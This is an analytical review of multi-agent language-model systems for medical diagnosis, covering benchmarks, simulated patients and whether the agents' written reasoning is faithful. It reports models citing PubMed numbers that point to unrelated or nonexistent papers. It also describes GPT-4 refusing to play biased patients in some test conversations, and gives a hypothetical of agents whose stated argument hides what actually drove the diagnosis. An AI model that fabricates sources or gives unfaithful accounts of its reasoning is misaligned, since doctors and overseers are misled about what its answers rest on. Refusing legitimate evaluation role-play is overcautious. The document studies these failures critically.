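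Nori and colleagues did not remove the roles one at a time, so their results can't show whether the panel needed Dr. Challenger, or whether Dr. Stewardship alone would have produced the same savings. Their one ablation kept all five roles and varied how many requests the panel could make per turn. Making single requests gave the same accuracy on the 56 hidden cases as making them in batches, and lowered the average cost by about a fifth, from $5,084 to $3,991.

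The ensemble also combined several complete work-ups, while o3 alone did only one. Running o3 alone several times and using another o3 call to choose the best answer might have reproduced much of the gain, as self-consistency reproduced much of MAC's gain.

The researchers developed the panel mainly with GPT-4.1, but it also improved the results of models from Google, Anthropic and others, by 11 points on average. The improvements were statistically significant for every model they tested in this comparison except o3 and o4-mini. Luck can't explain this pattern, so the panel's design clearly helps. It helps the strongest models least, presumably because they already keep track of alternative diagnoses without being told to.

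Nori and colleagues attribute these gains to structure. They say the panel gives weaker models a framework and stronger ones discipline, and that it may override habits the models picked up during training for general use. This is plausible, but it supports giving a model good instructions, which doesn't require five doctors. In MAC, the copies of one model at least sent one another messages. Here the same model writes both the objection and the reply, with the same knowledge and the same case information.

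A hospital may care less about what produces the savings than about their size. Running the models cost about 15 cents per case in the preprint, which Nori and colleagues reasonably call negligible beside thousands of dollars in tests. A cheap set of instructions that saves $3,000 is worth having whether or not the savings come from using a team of roles. The source of the savings matters to anyone deciding what to build next, because if they come from the advice in the instructions, adding a sixth or seventh doctor would be a waste of effort.

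Nori, Daswani and colleagues have released the code for *SDBench*, including the baseline's instructions and the prompts for the gatekeeper and judge. Outside researchers can now test a better-instructed single model on five synthetic cases, or on the full set if they get a licence from the journal.

### The physicians it beat

In the preprint, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain worked through the 56 hidden cases, using the same gatekeeper. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They gave 764 diagnoses at an average cost of $2,963, and 19.9% were correct. The most accurate physician got 41% right.

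The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* objected that the doctors couldn't use search engines, textbooks or AI, consult colleagues, or refer anyone to a specialist. The researchers also asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent under 12 minutes on each. In practice, doctors may take weeks over such a patient.

Nori and colleagues accept much of this. They barred search engines because the published cases and their answers were online, and because some search engines now add AI summaries. They chose generalists because the cases ranged across medicine, and they argue that no single doctor could master such a range. They call the physicians' score a first approximation and ask whether a model with both broad and specialised knowledge should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital team.

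The *Science* version partly addresses the complaint about references. Physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, according to Microsoft's announcement as reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Even with references, they scored far below the system's 83%. The references also made their work-ups more expensive than the budgeted panel's, at an average of $4,725 according to 凤凰网.

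The claim that the system is four times as accurate as doctors comes from comparing it with doctors who had no references. It was about 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who could look things up. EconoTimes also notes that the comparison did not include specialist teams. The judge would have marked a generalist wrong for recognising only that the 63-year-old woman had a rare disease of the connective tissues or blood, though sending her to the right clinic on that basis would have served her well.

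Nori and colleagues suggest that remote and poorly equipped clinics might gain the most, since their doctors often have no specialist to call. A generalist working alone is a more realistic comparison there. But such a clinic may also be unable to take a CT-guided biopsy or test it for a BRAF mutation, and the preprint lists the local availability of tests among the factors SDBench leaves out. Researchers could check whether the panel would still do well with only a basic laboratory by having the benchmark's gatekeeper refuse all other tests.

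Even a perfectly fair comparison with physicians would show little about the value of teamwork. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9%, nearly 43 points above the physicians with references, and the panel scored 47 points above them. The model therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the panel's lead without the five roles.

### Cases in which everyone is ill

The *Science* version added 325 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV-ED, another database from Beth Israel Deaconess. Their problems were more typical than those in the journal cases. The system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%, according to the paper's summary, as quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate*. The system's lead shrank from 47 points to about 34, mostly because the physicians did better on more familiar conditions.

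This is useful evidence that the system's success isn't limited to unusual cases. But the summary compares it only with physicians on these patients, not with GPT-5 alone. Brodeur's single o1 model had also done well on emergency records from this hospital.

Neither set of cases shows what the system would do with a healthy person. Nori and colleagues say that none of the journal patients was well or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often the system diagnoses diseases that people don't have (false positives). The emergency cases only partly address this, because all of those patients were ill enough for the hospital to admit them.

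When a disease is rare, false positives can outnumber correct diagnoses. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and ten of them have a serious rare disease. A system that finds eight of the ten, and wrongly diagnoses such a disease in 5% of the other 990, would make about 58 such diagnoses, of which eight would be correct. The same system would score 80% on a benchmark made up only of patients who have such diseases.

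The panel's roles could make this better or worse. Dr. Stewardship might spare a healthy person a scan, and Dr. Challenger might point out that no evidence supports a frightening diagnosis. But Dr. Hypothesis always ranks three diseases, and the developers tuned the design on cases that all had a disease to find. Nori and colleagues call for tests in which diseases are as common as they are in everyday practice. Microsoft's planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess would partly do this, since the hospital will send home many of the people in its emergency waiting room.

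## Agents that question a simulated patient

Language models diagnose fewer patients correctly when they have to ask for the facts of a case than when they read the same facts in a written summary. Two groups of researchers have built teams of agents to recover some of the lost accuracy, and both teams did better on simulated patients than simpler systems. However, much of the improvement came from better instructions and access to solved cases, and simulated patients don't reliably show how real patients would answer.

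### The same case as a conversation

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, measured the loss with a test called CRAFT-MD. They started with 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 from questions for the US medical licensing exam and the rest about skin diseases. A patient agent received each vignette, with instructions to answer in one sentence of plain language, reveal only what the question asked for, and invent nothing. The model playing the doctor asked one question at a time until it could give a confident diagnosis. The best model was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now outdated.

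Each model saw the cases in four forms. These are GPT-4's results:

| What GPT-4 had to work from | Choosing from four diagnoses | Naming a diagnosis unaided |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Its conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The patient's first reply only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| A summary of the patient's replies | 66.9% | 27.2% |

For the multiple-choice version of the conversation, the researchers deleted the diagnosis GPT-4 had reached and then gave GPT-4 the four options. If a model did not choose an option because it had too little information, they marked it wrong. They ran every conversation five times.

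The last row helps to explain the fall from 82.0% to 62.7%. GPT-4 may have failed to obtain important facts, or obtained them and failed to put them together. The summary contained only what the patient had revealed, rewritten as a paragraph, so it could fix the second problem but not the first. It recovered 4.2 of the 19.3 lost points when GPT-4 had options to choose from. Without options, it recovered 0.8 of 22.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from missing information. This estimate is rough because the summary drew on the patient's replies without the doctor's questions, and a reply such as "No, never" means little on its own.

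GPT-4's instructions also did little to prompt it to ask for some of the missing facts. They listed age, sex, symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history, but did not mention examination findings or test results, which some of the vignettes included.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Diagnostic Performance on JAMA Clinical Challenges* (2025) dealt with this by adding another agent. In 815 cases from a teaching series in the medical journal *JAMA*, a patient agent described the history and a "system" agent supplied examination findings, laboratory results and scans on request. Every model still lost accuracy:

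| Model | Vignette, with options | Conversation, with options | Conversation, no options |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 79.8% | 69.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 74.5% | 51.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 70.9% | 49.7% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, retrained by DeepSeek to reason like its R1 model | 69.0% | 34.0% | 9.3% |

The two versions of Llama scored almost the same on vignettes but nearly 16 points apart in conversation, so a good vignette score doesn't show that a model can question a patient. *AgentClinic* also found that scores on written exam questions only weakly predicted scores in simulated consultations. In *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy fell significantly when 608 neurosurgery questions became conversations.

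Doctors might lose accuracy in this format too. The dermatologists in Johri's study diagnosed 87% of the skin cases correctly without answer options, but they read the vignettes and did not question the patient agent. *AgentClinic* put three physicians through the same simulated consultations as the models. The physicians averaged 54%, close to GPT-4's 52%, but with an uncertainty of 28.5 points either way, this is very weak evidence about which is better.

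### Poor early lists and good final answers

An agent that chooses its own questions needs a sensible list of possible diseases early on, when it has the least information. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, found that models were much worse at producing this list than at naming the final diagnosis. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. Each case presents its findings in stages, with questions about the differential, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. The models did not have to question a patient, because they received the next findings regardless of their answers. Medical students marked the 16,254 responses from three runs of each case.

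The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential, but their failure rate for the final diagnosis was below 40%, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). Rao told reporters that the models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case".

The marking makes this contrast look larger than it is. A model failed a question if it missed any correct option or added a wrong one. If a model judged each of seven options correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would fail the whole question 79% of the time (1 − 0.8⁷). A question about the final diagnosis probably has fewer options that are hard to judge.

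Rao and colleagues also report a more lenient measure of accuracy. The models scored 81% to 90% overall on it, so it must give credit for partly correct answers. On this measure, the models still scored about 21 points lower on the differential than on the final diagnosis. The lenient measure may explain why Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, the hospital group's own announcement, reports over 90% accuracy on the final diagnosis. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so the models may do better in normal use.

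To penalise uneven performance, Rao and colleagues plotted five scores on the axes of a pentagon and used the area inside as an overall index. If the scores are a to e, the index is:

(ab + bc + cd + de + ea)/5

A model that scores 87% on all five tasks gets an index of 0.757. One that scores 95% on four tasks and 55% on the differential has the same average accuracy and gets 0.751. The index therefore hardly penalises a poor differential, which is the weakness the study found, and it ranks the models almost exactly as plain accuracy does.

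### A loop of questions, searches and diagnoses

Rose, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MEDDxAgent*, built a team that revises its list of diagnoses as it learns more. The orchestrator, which is itself a language model, keeps the patient's record and writes instructions for the other parts. One of the paper's examples is a nine-year-old girl who is short of breath:

1. The orchestrator sets goals for the conversation, such as finding out when the breathlessness began. A doctor agent asks up to five questions, and a simulated patient answers them. The girl has been getting worse for a few days and reports "a whooping cough".
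2. The orchestrator adds her answers to the record and requests a search. A retrieval agent picks up to three search terms, looks them up in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and summarises the results. Here it reads about whooping cough and two other conditions that affect the airways.
3. A diagnosis agent uses the record and the summary to rank ten diseases. In some of the tests it also sees five solved cases that resemble the patient's. Its first list has whooping cough at the top and croup, an infection that narrows the upper airway, in second place.

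The team then repeats the loop. By the final list, croup, the correct diagnosis, had moved to first place. One of the solved cases was a four-year-old with croup who had breathlessness and "a whooping cough". Rose and colleagues say the team tended to rely on its searches in the first round and neglect the solved cases until later, which may have happened here.

The orchestrator can stop after a set number of rounds or when the ranked list stops changing. In the main experiments, the researchers fixed the number at one, two or three, so the orchestrator didn't have to determine whether it had enough information. They also tried letting it choose the next step, so that it could question the patient again if a search raised a new doubt. This usually made the results worse. With GPT-4o, the agents got 86% of respiratory cases right after three rounds in a fixed order and 81% when the orchestrator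 chose. The Llama models often kept asking questions instead of searching or revising the diagnosis.

The table compares the team with a simpler system that only questions the patient before giving its list. Both could ask up to 15 questions, and each figure is the share of 100 patients for whom the right disease came first:

| Model | Respiratory: questions only | Respiratory: team | Skin: questions only | Skin: team | Rare: questions only | Rare: team |
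|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 86% | 46% | 54% | 36% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 68% | 36% | 42% | 31% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 58% | 11% | 12% | 11% | 7% |

Most of these gains are too large to be due to chance, but the solved cases probably explain more of them than the teamwork does. After five questions, GPT-4o alone was right in 45% of respiratory cases and 11% of rare ones. With the diagnosis agent and its solved cases, it was right in 72% and 50%. Adding the searches raised accuracy by only two more points in respiratory cases and one in rare ones. Solved cases of similar patients helped just as much when GPT-4o had a respiratory patient's complete record, raising its accuracy from 69% to 96%.

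Those respiratory patients are synthetic, and a program generated 1.3 million of them from only 49 diseases, so a close match is easy to find. A clinic would need a large store of confirmed diagnoses to get the same help. A single model could also use such a store if a program found the matching cases for it.

The skin cases show the effect of the searches more clearly, because similar cases didn't help there and the researchers left them out. After five questions, GPT-4o got 40% right alone, 49% with searches and 52% as part of the full team. In all three sets, the agents chose from a closed list of 49 respiratory, 394 skin or 102 rare diseases, which is an advantage doctors don't have.

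### What each part of MeDxAgent contributed

The similarly named MeDxAgent has no closed list. Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026, *MeDxAgent*) tested it on MeDxBench, their collection of 4,421 cases from exam questions, teaching vignettes and published case reports. More than half of its 4,113 disease names refer to rare conditions. The patient agent sees the case description without the diagnosis, so it can't give away the answer, and it must reply "I don't know" to anything the description doesn't cover. By contrast, the gatekeeper in Microsoft's SDBench knows the diagnosis and invents missing results.

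The baseline already has two agents. One asks the questions, and the other lists three diagnoses after each reply, with a confidence score for each. The consultation ends when a diagnosis reaches 95% confidence or after 20 turns. Sanghvi and colleagues then changed the instructions, the timing of certain questions and finally the number of agents, keeping the best version at each stage. These are the results with GPT-4o:

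| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.1% |
| Knows how many turns remain | 48.6% |
| Asks for age and sex first | 49.8% |
| Both of these instructions | 51.7% |
| Both, and compares the leading diagnoses from turn 2 | 34.7% |
| Both, and compares the leading diagnoses from turn 5 | 50.4% |
| Both, and compares the leading diagnoses from turn 10 | 52.8% |
| Turn-10 version with a summariser | 54.9% |
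| Turn-10 version with ten physician agents | 51.1% |
| Turn-10 version with a database of diseases and symptoms | 51.7% |
| Turn-10 version with an agent that looks for missing evidence | 50.6% |
| Turn-10 version with all four additions (MeDxAgent) | 57.4% |
| Whole case at once, no conversation | 66.8% |

MeDxAgent scored 10.3 points higher than the baseline, and 5.7 of those points came before the researchers added any agents. Asking every patient's age and sex at the start alone added 2.7 points. It accounted for the improvement in 39 cases involving children, where the baseline had treated the patients as adults and overlooked childhood diseases.

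Timing had the largest effect. In the versions that compare the leading diagnoses, the questioner sees the current list and asks the question that would best distinguish between the diseases on it. Starting this at turn 10 helped slightly, but starting at turn 2 cut accuracy to 34.7%, well below the baseline. If early lists are as poor as Rao and colleagues found, a questioner that relies on them will spend its turns choosing between wrong diseases. The simulated patient may have exaggerated the drop. The questioner had instructions to favour test results and other objective findings, which clinic staff could have obtained, but the simulated patient replied "I don't know" in 69% of turns.

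Of the four additions, only the summariser helped on its own. It rewrites the conversation as a case summary before the diagnosing agent reads it, as Johri and colleagues had done. The ten physician agents, nine of them specialists, lowered accuracy because their repeated suggestions raised the confidence score and ended consultations too soon. They all ran on GPT-4o, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, as with the panels of copies described earlier. The agent that looked for missing evidence tended to seek support for the leading diagnosis, even when that diagnosis was wrong.

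With all four additions, though, the system scored 2.5 points higher than the summariser alone, and removing any one of them lowered the score by 1.4 to 3.0 points. Sanghvi and colleagues conclude that agents that lower the score individually can raise it in combination. They suggest that the physicians and the database supply a wider range of diseases, so the search for missing evidence no longer focuses on one favoured diagnosis.

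That may be right, but the benefit is uneven. On the two sets of published case reports, which make up over 40% of the benchmark, the full team scored exactly the same as the version with only a summariser. The reported average also gives the five sets of cases equal weight regardless of size, so eleven extra correct answers in the smallest set, the 200 cases from CRAFT-MD, account for 1.1 of the 2.5 points.

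The full team also used far more computation. From the tenth turn, it made about 15 model calls for each question it asked, compared with two for the baseline. The study did not include a baseline that used the extra calls to get repeated answers from the diagnosing agent.

MeDxAgent's 57.4% isn't comparable with the CRAFT-MD scores above, because the two studies have opposite rules for answers that are broader or narrower than the correct diagnosis. If the correct diagnosis is Hodgkin's lymphoma and a model says "lymphoma", Johri and colleagues count it as right and Sanghvi and colleagues count it as wrong. If the correct diagnosis is melanoma and the model names a particular type of melanoma, only Sanghvi and colleagues count it as right.

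### Do stronger models gain less from a team?

Sanghvi and colleagues also ran the system on two newer models, without adjusting it for them:

| Model | Baseline | MeDxAgent | Gain | Whole case at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 57.4% | 10.3 | 66.8% |
| Grok-4.1 (xAI) | 51.5% | 53.8% | 2.3 | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.5% | 54.5% | 3.0 | 69.3% |

The model with the lowest baseline gained by far the most, which fits the idea that a team adds less to a strong model. Microsoft's panel showed a similar pattern. But the models rank differently in the last column, which shows their accuracy when given the whole case. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate there than Grok-4.1, yet it gained more than four times as much from the team. Grok-4.1 also ran in a fast version without extended reasoning, so it isn't a good example of a strong model.

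Sanghvi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o gained more because its baseline was further below its whole-case score. That explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek, which started 17.8 points below its whole-case score, close to GPT-4o's 19.7, but recovered only 3.0 of those points. The whole-case score also isn't a strict ceiling. On the CRAFT-MD cases, the GPT-4o team scored 66.5% in conversation, while GPT-4o with the whole case scored 65.5%.

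A simpler explanation is that the researchers designed the system around GPT-4o. They chose the instructions, the switch at turn 10 and the 95% stopping rule based on how well GPT-4o performed with them. Another model may form a useful list sooner, or report 95% confidence too readily. On the 988 PubMed case reports, the full team raised GPT-4o's score by 5.7 points but lowered Grok-4.1's by 5.6 and DeepSeek's by 5.3. If the extra agents just had little left to add, those two scores would not have fallen this much. With every case weighted equally, the overall gains are about 9.8 points for GPT-4o, 1.5 for Grok-4.1 and 2.2 for DeepSeek.

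In MEDDxAgent, by contrast, the weakest of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, gained the least on skin diseases and lost accuracy on rare ones. Rose and colleagues found that the larger models made better use of repeated rounds. A model may need a certain level of ability before it can use what other agents give it. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent scores above about 45%. MeDxAgent's results don't fit that finding well, since all three of its baselines were above that level and all three averages rose.

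Baseline accuracy doesn't predict the gain in these studies. To test whether stronger models benefit less from working in a team, researchers would need to tune the team separately for each of several models and give each single model as much computation as its team.

### A patient who answers from a file

The simulated patients in these tests don't forget when their pain began or play down a symptom for fear of what it means. Rose and colleagues print one patient file, for a man with an ear infection, that rates his pain at 6 out of 10, how precisely he can locate it at 8, and how suddenly it came on at 2. Few people in pain could give such figures, and most wouldn't begin their account where the doctor wanted.

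The patient agents follow their files closely. Sanghvi and colleagues had a language model check 84,739 replies, and it rated 97.2% of them accurate. That still leaves about one error for every two consultations, and most of the errors were omissions of something in the file. Johri's patient agent was almost never wrong about facts in the vignette. It used technical medical language in only 7% of the conversations that dermatologists checked, although every vignette contained such language.

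In other ways, a simulated patient is harder to diagnose than a person. MeDxAgent's patient replied "I don't know" in 58% of turns, which Sanghvi and colleagues acknowledge real patients rarely do. A person can usually say whether they have a cough or a rash, even if nobody wrote it down, and a doctor can examine them. When asked about a symptom the vignette didn't mention, Johri's patient agent sometimes denied having it. A false "no" is worse than "I don't know" because it can rule out the right disease. The fall in accuracy between a vignette and a simulated conversation could therefore be larger or smaller than the fall with real patients.

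The model that plays the patient also affects the doctor's score. In *AgentClinic*, GPT-4 as the doctor was right in 52% of cases when the patient was also GPT-4, 48% when it was GPT-3.5 and 46% when it was the open model Mixtral. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 gave fuller replies. A patient model that gives fuller replies may therefore raise the score by as much as some of MeDxAgent's extra agents do.

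*AgentClinic* also varied the length of the consultation. The doctor agent normally had 20 exchanges in which to question the patient or request tests. With only ten, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%. With 30, it was slightly lower than with 20, perhaps because the model had more text to keep track of. MEDDxAgent's simple questioner also gained little after 10 to 15 questions. A system that needs 20 questions may not have time to ask them in a busy clinic.

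*AgentClinic* added biases to some patients' instructions to make them more difficult. One patient distrusted the doctor because of the doctor's sexual orientation, for instance, and others fixed on a particular illness. The paper covers 23 such biases, some given to the patient and some to the doctor. With GPT-4 playing the parts, patients' reasoning biases lowered accuracy from 52% to 48%, and their social prejudices lowered it by less than one point. GPT-4's accuracy had a margin of error of 3.3 points either way, so even the larger drop may be noise. With Mixtral, patients' prejudices lowered accuracy by about four points, probably because a distrustful patient shared less.

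These small effects may reflect the model's behavior more than patients'. In the tests of gender bias, GPT-4 openly refused to act on its instructions in 25 of 215 conversations. A model trained to be fair and helpful is poorly suited to playing someone unfair and unhelpful. The biased patients also reported less confidence in their doctors and less willingness to follow the treatment or come back. But they were still under instruction to distrust the doctor when they gave those ratings, so the ratings partly reflect that instruction.

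None of these studies tested whether a model told to be suspicious or frightened leaves out the same facts as a suspicious or frightened person. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an Oxford experiment in which chatbots identified 95% of conditions by themselves but less than 35% when real people presented the cases.

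## Whether the agents' discussion explains the diagnosis

A team of agents leaves a written record of its discussion, which a doctor could read before deciding whether to act on the diagnosis. People who call that record an explanation may mean that they can follow the reasoning, that they can check its sources, or that it is faithful, which means it states what actually produced the diagnosis. Researchers have mostly measured how clear, complete or well sourced the reasoning is, but a discussion can score highly on all three without being faithful. The most direct test of faithfulness so far is to change a finding in the case and see whether an agent's diagnosis changes too.

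### A sound argument that did not produce the answer

Suppose a 52-year-old man is tired, has aching knuckles and has recently developed diabetes. A blood test shows a high level of ferritin, a protein that stores iron. Three agents discuss his record and diagnose haemochromatosis, an inherited disorder in which the body absorbs too much iron. They point out that it can cause all his symptoms and the high ferritin, and they cite a real guideline for each statement. A doctor could follow the whole argument and check every source.

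His referral letter also has the words "Iron Overload Clinic" at the top. When an engineer deletes them and runs the case again, the agents diagnose type 2 diabetes and osteoarthritis. When the engineer restores the clinic's name and changes the ferritin result to normal, the agents diagnose haemochromatosis again. So the name produced the diagnosis, although the agents never mention it in their discussion.

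The original diagnosis may well be right, so nobody would notice the problem. But the next patient at the clinic might have high ferritin from heavy drinking, and the agents would probably give the same diagnosis with equally good references. A fourth agent wouldn't help much, because it would read the same letter.

### How DeepRare links a diagnosis to its sources

DeepRare is a multi-agent system for rare diseases whose developers emphasise that users can trace its reasoning. Zhao, Wu and colleagues, a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published it in *Nature* in 2026. According to *GraphRareBench* (2026), a central agent coordinates more than 40 specialised tools and knowledge sources. It can start from a written description, a list of standard terms for the patient's symptoms, or a file of genetic variants. The work falls into roughly three steps:

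1. Some tools convert the description into standard terms, so that "floppy baby", for example, becomes "hypotonia". Databases can then match it.
2. Other tools look for similar cases, search the medical literature, and analyse the symptoms and any genetic data.
3. The central agent combines what they return into a ranked list of diseases, with a rationale and references.

A doctor using DeepRare can go from a disease on its list to the reasoning behind it, and from there to a case report or database entry. Many of DeepRare's tools are search programs rather than agents, so it depends more on looking things up than on debate.

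Looking things up matters because models cite poorly from memory. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) gave several models 36 scenarios about pairs of easily confused nerve and muscle diseases. They told three of the models to support every claim with a paper's PubMed number. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 different numbers, but only 88 belonged to papers about nerve and muscle diseases. Another 455 belonged to real papers in unrelated fields, and 34 matched no paper. A doctor who checked only that a paper existed would usually have been falsely reassured.

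### What the specialists checked

Ahmed and colleagues quote these results from the *Nature* article:

| Measure | DeepRare's result | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease first | 57.18% | Ahmed and colleagues do not name the datasets |
| Right disease first | 78% | MME set of RareBench |
| Right disease in top three | 85% | MME set of RareBench |
| Accuracy of references | 95.4% | 180 cases drawn at random from eight datasets |

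Other accounts of DeepRare give different figures. Xu and colleagues report 70.6% accuracy across 3,604 patients and 95.2% agreement among experts on 50 complex cases. LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* reports 6,401 cases in the first evaluation. These accounts may describe different versions of DeepRare or different parts of the evaluation, so the percentages in one can't be assumed to apply to the number of patients in another.

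The MME set has 40 cases, so 78% is about 31 of them. Yuan and colleagues' mixed-vendor team, which had no search tools, ranked the right disease first in 16 or 17 of the same cases. That suggests searching helps much more than discussion. But the two studies used different models and judges, and DeepRare may have been able to find published reports of some of these patients.

Ten specialists in rare diseases checked the references, with three rating each case. According to *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases*, they judged whether each reference was reliable and directly relevant to the diagnostic conclusion. They repeatedly found plausible web addresses that did not exist, and references that were irrelevant because DeepRare had reached the wrong diagnosis.

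A high score for references is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. If DeepRare ranked the wrong disease first in about 43% of the 180 cases, and all of the faulty references (4.6%) came from those cases, only about 11% of the references there were faulty. This assumes that correctly and incorrectly diagnosed cases had equally many references. Some of the sound references may have supported the correct disease further down the list. Even so, a doctor looking at a wrong first choice would usually have seen good references beside it.

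The specialists' task also couldn't show whether the references had influenced the ranking. The central agent might have recognised a disease from its training and then found papers that supported that diagnosis. Researchers could test this by withholding a paper, or replacing it with one that contains evidence for another disease, and checking whether the ranking changes.

Ahmed and colleagues tested their own system, which supplies GPT-4.1 with statements from a medical database, each linked to a paper, and prompts it to write an answer from them. The researchers planted clinical errors in 15 cases, and in 12 of these the model avoided the error by relying on what it had learned in training. That is good for patients, but it means the supplied evidence didn't determine those answers. The researchers nonetheless describe every claim in the system's output as traceable to that evidence.

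Their check of 200 claims against the cited papers is also weaker than the reported 99% support suggests. The cited paper's abstract directly supported the claim in 53% of cases and contradicted it in 1%. In the other 46%, the abstract was on the right topic but did not state the claim, and the researchers counted these cases as support. The checker was GPT-4.1, the model that had written the answers.

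Repeating a DeepRare diagnosis can also be difficult. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a separate run of the system, which took 5 to 10 minutes per case. The original set-up could not be fully reproduced, partly because one of its case-search services was offline. *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (2026) gives an example of DeepRare results that could not be reproduced. A hospital that wanted to be able to investigate a diagnosis later would therefore need to keep copies of what each search returned.

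### An evidence tree

In some teams, the agents write in a fixed format instead of conversing freely. *Tree-of-Reasoning* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree with three levels: the diagnosis, the reasoning for it, and the findings that support the reasoning. In one example, the diagnosis is aspiration pneumonia, a lung infection caused by inhaling food or fluid. The reasoning is that the scan suggests an infection, and the findings include patches in both lungs and a history of choking on food.

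Four agents build the trees. One reads the patient's history, another the laboratory results, another the scan reports and another the pathology reports. When their conclusions conflict, they review one another's trees for up to two rounds and then merge them. These agents start with different evidence, unlike a panel whose members all read the same vignette.

Peng and colleagues tested the system on the records of 952 hospital patients, many of whom had several diseases. The agents had to pick each patient's real diagnoses from a list that also contained other diseases from the same department. The F1 score was 62.7% for the full system, 51.1% when the agents wrote ordinary prose instead of trees, and 57.2% without mutual review. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind all the agents, scored 46.6% alone. The tree format thus seems to help the agents keep track of evidence, whether or not it shows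 why they chose an answer.

The tree can also help a reader find weak reasoning. In one published case, a 76-year-old woman had breast cancer and a suspicious area in her thyroid gland. The tree gives "thyroid cancer" as a diagnosis, but the reasoning below it describes the findings as concerning for cancer or an autoimmune disease. Thyroid cancer was correct and was one of the options the agents could choose. The tree doesn't explain why they chose it over the autoimmune disease, so the list of options may have influenced them.

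The format has no separate place for evidence against a diagnosis. In the pneumonia example, a second branch, for tuberculosis, lists a negative tuberculosis test as supporting evidence, with a note that such tests can miss the disease. A reader who tallied the evidence would count this result in favor of tuberculosis, even though it makes tuberculosis less likely.

Three doctors scored the explanations from 0 to 5 on relevance and completeness. Relevance meant keeping to the case and leaving out unnecessary information, and the evidence tree averaged 4.43, about the same as two other medical agent teams. Completeness meant including all the key evidence, and the evidence tree averaged 4.0, while no other system scored above 3.5. Neither score measures whether the listed evidence produced the diagnosis, which the doctors couldn't have known from reading the explanations.

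### A map of issues, positions and arguments

Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedCollab*, use a more elaborate format based on a method for recording debates. An issue is a clinical question, and a position is a diagnosis that would answer it. The argument connects that diagnosis to evidence in the patient's record and to medical knowledge. For a man who fell from a ladder, the map might read:

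- **Issue:** Why is he anaemic?
- **Position:** He has a haemothorax, a collection of blood around the lung.
- **Argument:** A broken rib can tear blood vessels, and blood lost into the chest can cause anaemia.
- **Evidence:** His scan shows a broken rib and fluid beside the lung.
- **Reference:** A medical paper describes bleeding after rib fractures.

A general practitioner agent picks up to five specialist agents, and any that find no relevant evidence drop out. A verifier agent then scores each position from 0 to 1 for support in the record, support in medical knowledge, plausibility and freedom from contradiction. Positions that average at least 0.7 can be used in a chain such as "rib fracture, leading to haemothorax, leading to anaemia".

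The scores also determine how much each specialist counts. After each round, the program multiplies a specialist's weight by exp(−0.8σ), where σ is 1 minus the average score of its positions, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If one specialist averages 0.9 in every round and another 0.5, the first counts about 3.6 times as much after four rounds. A doctor could see from these numbers whose argument prevailed, which an ordinary transcript doesn't show.

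However, the verifier is a language model, so its scores depend on its judgement. The reference can come from PubMed or from the model's own medical knowledge, which gives a reader no source to look up.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o. They named the right primary diagnosis in 76.9% of cases from ClinicalBench, a set of 1,500 Chinese and English cases, and in 57.7% of 983 American hospital records. GPT-4o alone scored 65.5% and 53.4%. Without the verifier's checks, the team scored 49.7% and 41.5%, well below GPT-4o alone. Removing the disease chains lowered the scores by a similar amount. Removing either part therefore seems to have disrupted the system, so these tests can't show how much that part adds to an ordinary GPT-4o answer.

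Zhan and colleagues compared the reports with reference reports and had a sample of 304 cases scored from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance, completeness and medical correctness. Two chief physicians rated two example cases per department and explained their ratings, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro used as a guide to score the rest. On the ClinicalBench sample, it gave MedCollab 4.81 for medical correctness and GPT-4o working alone 3.83.

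A language-model judge may miss faults that doctors would notice. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, three neurologists rated the answers linked to papers 0.67 to 1.65 points easier to verify than those GPT-4.1 wrote from memory. The language models that judged the same answers missed this difference because they couldn't look up the citations. Zhan and colleagues call MedCollab's reports "more faithful", but they measured agreement with medical evidence and with reports written by doctors, and the haemochromatosis argument would do well on both.

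### Changing a finding to see whether the diagnosis changes

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what the agents' answers depend on. Its method, counterfactual case editing, draws on the practice in medical training of asking how the diagnosis would change if a key finding were absent.

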